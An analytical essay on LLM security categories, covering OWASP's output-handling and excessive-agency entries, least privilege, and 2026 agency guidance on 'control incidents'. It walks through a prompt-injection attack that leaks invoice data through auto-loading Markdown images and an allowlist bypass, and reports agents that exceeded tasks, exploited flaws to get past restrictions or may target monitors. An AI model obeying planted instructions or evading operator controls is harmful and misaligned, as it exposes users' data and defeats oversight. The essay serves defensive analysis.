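Public vulnerability registers show a similar pattern. CVE-2023-29374, assigned in April 2023 before OWASP had published its first list, describes a LangChain component that answered arithmetic questions by having the model write Python code and then running whatever it returned. Anyone who could phrase the question could get the model to write other code. LangChain later switched the component to a library that only evaluates numerical expressions. CVE-2024-3402 describes ChuanhuChatGPT, a free web interface for chat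 models, which checked what users typed but not what the model returned, so a script in an answer could run in the user's browser.

MITRE's weakness register now includes CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output. It covers products that fail to check such output against a security, content or privacy policy. This is broader than the flaws in the table, because a chatbot that insults a customer may violate a content policy, and output encoding cannot fix that.

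### Output that nobody can predict

Encoding works without anyone having to predict the text, whether a stranger types it into a web form or a model writes it. The unpredictability of model output is therefore a poor reason to treat improper output handling as new, though the argument is common. Unpredictability mostly makes testing less informative, as it does with prompt injection.

Improper output handling matters more when the output is supposed to be a command. Many companies let staff ask questions of a database in plain English and have the model write the SQL. A parameterised query keeps a value from altering a command, but here the model writes the whole command, as the developer intends, so there is nothing to encode. The developer can reject queries that don't start with "select", or better, connect to the database with an account that can only read. The read-only account limits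 what any output could do rather than checking the output, and such limits are the usual remedy for excessive agency.

OWASP says improper output handling concerns insufficient scrutiny of outputs, which separates it from excessive agency, but it lists text passed to a command line under both entries. A workable test is whether checking the text would make it safe. If so, the flaw is in the output handling, but if even a well-formed command could do unacceptable damage, the model has excessive agency.

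### Images that load by themselves

The best candidate for something new is the automatic loading of images in chat answers. Many chat products display Markdown, a simple notation in which a line of text can stand for an image at a web address. When an answer contains such a line, the user's browser or app fetches the image without a click.

An attacker plants an instruction in a document that an assistant will read. The instruction is to end the answer with an image from the attacker's server and to put the total of the user's latest invoice in the image's address. If the model follows the instruction, the user's browser requests that address, and the attacker reads the total in the server's log. A filter that removes scripts doesn't prevent this, because no script runs.

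Advertisers have long used invisible pictures to learn whether somebody has opened an email, which is why many mail programs block remote images. The sender can't put the reader's invoice total in the image's address, because they don't know it. An AI assistant gives attackers a new way to exploit this old flaw. The attacker's address and the user's private data are in the same context window, and the model can combine them into a single image address.

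The remedies come from web security, and they can be bypassed. A site can tell browsers to load images only from an approved list of servers. Microsoft had such a list for its Copilot assistant, but the researchers who found EchoLeak got around it by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on the list.

Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry explicitly covers images and other resources that load automatically. It also covers terminals and programming tools that interpret ANSI escape sequences, codes hidden in text that can move the cursor, change colours or erase a line. Such codes in a model's output could erase a warning from a programmer's screen. Security researchers had described terminal attacks using these codes by 2003, so only the source of the text is new.

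### The fall to tenth place

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, even though the entry now covers more. Invicti says the risks above it became more urgent and this one did not shrink. That may be right, since a ranking shows only relative importance, but the same explanation could apply to any entry that fell.

The low rank is a little surprising, because improper output handling is usually a fixable flaw in one product, the kind that vulnerability databases tend to record. Invicti names only prompt injection and misinformation as entries on which the votes and the incidents diverged sharply, so output handling probably did poorly on both. Perhaps the people who record these flaws label them cross-site scripting or command injection, as they would in any other software. Security teams that already test for those flaws may also see little reason to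 vote for a separate entry. If either explanation is right, the category fell partly because older categories already cover the same flaws, and its low rank is no reason to skip output encoding.

### Three kinds of excess

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy.

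Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The developer installs a ready-made mail extension that can also send messages. A stranger's email then gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have removed the excess in any of the three:

- functionality, by choosing an extension that only reads mail
- permissions, by logging in to the mail service with read-only access
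- autonomy, by making the user review each message and press "send"

Any one of these would have stopped the theft, whereas a limit on how many messages the assistant can send per hour would only have reduced how much was stolen.

Functionality and permissions largely overlap in this example, but the distinction matters when a tool is open-ended. An assistant whose only tool reads mail can't send mail, even if its login would allow it. With a command line, the same assistant can do anything its login allows, so only the login's permissions limit it. This is presumably why OWASP recommends avoiding tools that can run any shell command, and suggests that an application that needs to save a file should have a tool that does only that.

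OWASP's other examples are ordinary lapses in software administration. A developer replaces an extension with a better one after a trial but leaves the old one installed. An extension that should only read from a database connects with an account that can also change and delete records. Another opens every user's files with one powerful account instead of the requesting user's login, creating a confused deputy problem.

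### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges they need to do their job. Permissions in OWASP's sense are privileges, and so are the tools a model can call. NIST's long-standing catalogue of security controls for federal agencies has separate controls for "least privilege" and "least functionality", which correspond closely to OWASP's permissions and functionality. OWASP also recommends checking every request that a model's tools make to other systems. It calls this complete mediation, which is another of the eight principles.

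The flaw and the remedy in these two parts are half a century old. The remedy has become harder to apply because the principle of least privilege assumes that somebody knows in advance what a program needs to do. A program that prints payslips needs the payroll file and a printer. An assistant asked to "sort out my travel" might need the calendar, the mailbox, a payment card and a passport number, or none of these, depending on what comes up. A developer who can't list the actions in advance tends to allow them all.

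The word "excessive" also makes the category hard to measure. Whether a permission was excessive depends on what the task needed, and after an accident almost any permission that contributed to it will look unnecessary. Such hindsight may inflate the number of incidents that OWASP's classifiers assign to excessive agency, and may have contributed to the category's rise in the 2026 list.

### Whether autonomy is a new kind of excess

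OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Banks guard against a similar problem by requiring a second signature on large payments, and accountants by separating the person who approves an invoice from the person who pays it, a rule known as separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder called the computer version separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because a single accident or deception is not enough to open it. An application in which the model drafts a message and the user presses "send" follows the same principle.

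Software that acts without human confirmation was causing damage before generative AI. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after an update left old code active on one of its servers and the software sent millions of unintended orders. In OWASP's terms, the leftover code would be excessive functionality and the missing confirmation would be excessive autonomy.

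The case for novelty begins with where a developer can require a second approval. In a conventional program, people wrote every action the program can take, so a reviewer can find the dangerous ones in the code and add a confirmation before each. An agent's developer writes the tools, but the model's output determines which of them run, in what order and with what values. Fetching a page, saving a file and installing a package may each be harmless, but a particular sequence of the three may not be, and no one wrote that sequence in the code for a reviewer to find. Asking the user to confirm every step would bring back the problem of approval by habit.

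Separation of duties was designed for people, though, and people also choose their own actions. An employee can combine permitted steps to commit fraud, and auditors have dealt with that for centuries. On this view, an agent needs the controls a company already applies to its staff, and what is new is that a program needs them.

Requiring a second approval is mostly a sound control, but the second approver has to be independent of the first. With a clerk and a manager, the control depends on the two usually not colluding. If a company has one copy of a model check the work of another, both may well make the same mistake for the same reason. American security agencies took account of this in their October 2026 guidance on AI agents. According to the lawyers' summary in National Law Review, the agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident, with cross-checks by models from outside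 the family of the model involved.

Autonomy is therefore the only part of excessive agency with a partly new flaw, which is that the program takes a sequence of actions nobody wrote. The remedies are still the old ones, but they work less well than before.

### Harm with no attacker

Excessive agency has never required an attacker. OWASP's first entry on it, *LLM08*, listed hallucination and poorly written but innocent prompts among the causes, alongside prompt injection. Invicti gives an example in which a user asks a programming assistant to check a codebase for problems. The assistant reports a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. OWASP could list this under misinformation as easily as under excessive agency. Least privilege would not have prevented it, because filing tickets was the assistant's job,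 but having a person check the ticket first might have.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered harm without an attacker. The first reason they gave for least privilege was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed cases that are harder to describe as malfunctions, in which agents they were training or testing reached outside systems without authorisation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who sells protection against such incidents and whose own tally is over 80. Even the lower count depends on what the laboratories noticed and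 chose to publish.

Some of these cases fit the old categories quite well. According to the same article, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The network connection was a permission the task didn't need, and removing it would have prevented the harm regardless of what the agents did.

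Least privilege explains less when an agent gets past a restriction that was in place. The operator withheld the permission, and the agent obtained it by exploiting a flaw. Designers of secure systems have long expected outsiders to search for such flaws, but they have seldom expected a program to do so while carrying out its assigned work. Human approval, OWASP's remedy, also helps little because an agent bypassing a restriction won't ask for approval, and laboratories run long tasks with little supervision in order to train and measure agents that can work alone.

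### The October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

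An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or a backdoor planted in the model count as instructed. Forwarding invoices to an outsider is therefore not a control incident if the agent was following instructions in a stranger's email, but it could be one if the agent did it as a quick way to finish its task. The damage is identical in both cases, and the mail server's log might be too.

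A second footnote contrasts this with the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent breaking into another company's computers can be both, but a control incident can also be an unauthorised payment, an unauthorised message to an outsider, or a movement of machinery.

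The definition reverses the view CISA took two years earlier. SecurityWeek quotes the definition used in a 2024 exercise, which covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or of systems connected to it.

The Mitiga article objects that the new definition leaves out agents hijacked by prompt injection, which are the ones most companies will encounter. This overstates the gap, because a hijacked agent that leaks data is still a cybersecurity incident, with its own established procedures. The more practical problem is that responders have to know the cause before they can choose the category. If an agent reads forty web pages and then does something alarming, it might have followed an instruction planted on one of them, and finding out could take weeks.

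Other cases are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Suppose one agent acts on a message from another agent that has gone beyond its task. The footnotes don't make clear whether the sender counts as an "adversarial source". Or suppose an operator tells an agent to attack every machine it can reach, mistakenly believing that all of them are simulated. If the agent attacks a real company, it has followed its instructions but done something the operator never intended. The agencies' wording covers both explicit and implicit policies, so they would probably call this a control incident, though the fault lies mostly with the operator.

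Much of the agencies' advice is conventional. Their first practice begins with least privilege, and they also recommend short lists of permitted network destinations and a way to stop an agent quickly. Other advice treats the agent almost as an intruder, telling operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Operators are also told to treat the output they monitor as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitoring software, an unusual case of improper output handling in which the monitoring software is the vulnerable component.

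According to the National Law Review summary, recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This recommendation has no obvious precedent in computer security. Unlike a hacked server that is being restored, a model might learn from the incident if it continues to train on the record of it.

### Why an attack taxonomy has no place for these cases

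Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks under five headings, and three of them (the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge) are blank when there is no attacker. Treating the agent as the attacker, with its tools as its capabilities, would not fit the NIST taxonomy. The taxonomy classifies attacks on AI systems, and here the AI system would be attacking something else. The organisation whose computers the agent entered has suffered an ordinary intrusion, which it can describe with ATT&CK whether a person or a program issued the commands.

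Leaving these cases out is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but other schemes have had categories that fit them for years. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed six accidental failures in 2019, including reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward finds an unintended way to score well. An agent that breaks into a system to get a better test result fits that description fairly well. A slide deck by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, cites a 2021 white paper that classed data poisoning and model extraction as intentional AI incidents and unauthorised decisions as unintentional ones.

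NIST has been working towards the same division. Its January 2026 *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* separates the risks of adversarial data and insecure models from the risk that a model harms security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident response guide in two, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

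### The agentic list, entry by entry

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers both attacks and accidents. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list covers models that are components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that are actors with tools and memory. Excessive agency is hard to place in either group, and OWASP cross-references it to the agentic list. The table pairs each agentic entry with the most similar older category.

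| Agentic entry | Closest older flaw | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Code injection, by way of prompt injection | The planted text can redirect a whole series of actions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Confused deputy, lack of least privilege | Each call may be permitted while the combination does harm |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege escalation, shared or stolen logins | Agents pass their users' rights on to other agents |
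| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Compromised software libraries | A tool's description can itself contain an instruction |
| Unexpected code execution | Remote code execution | The model writes the code |
| Memory and context poisoning | Stored cross-site scripting | The stored text works as an instruction or a false fact |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Unauthenticated messages between services | Messages are in ordinary language, so a strict format is harder to enforce |
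| Cascading failures | Chain reactions in connected systems, such as power grids | A plausible wrong answer spreads without causing an error |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Confidence tricks, excessive trust in machines | The persuasive party is a program |
| Rogue agents | None in software, though dishonest employees come close | The program departs from its task |

The first seven entries restate known software flaws, each complicated by the addition of a language model. For several of them, the existing fix still solves most of the problem. Signing the messages between agents, for example, shows who sent them, though not whether the sender had been hijacked. Engineers and psychologists had already studied problems like those in the entries on cascading failures and misplaced trust, but those earlier problems never appeared in a list of attacks on software.

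Rogue agents are the exception. OWASP's entry covers any agent that departs from its intended function or scope, whether or not an attacker caused it. Ten months later, NIST, NSA and CISA instead defined a control incident by who gave the instruction. OWASP's definition is easier to apply during an incident, when people know only that an agent is doing something it shouldn't. The agencies' definition is more useful afterwards, because a hijacked agent calls for a search for the planted text, while an agent that exceeded its task on its own may need different training.
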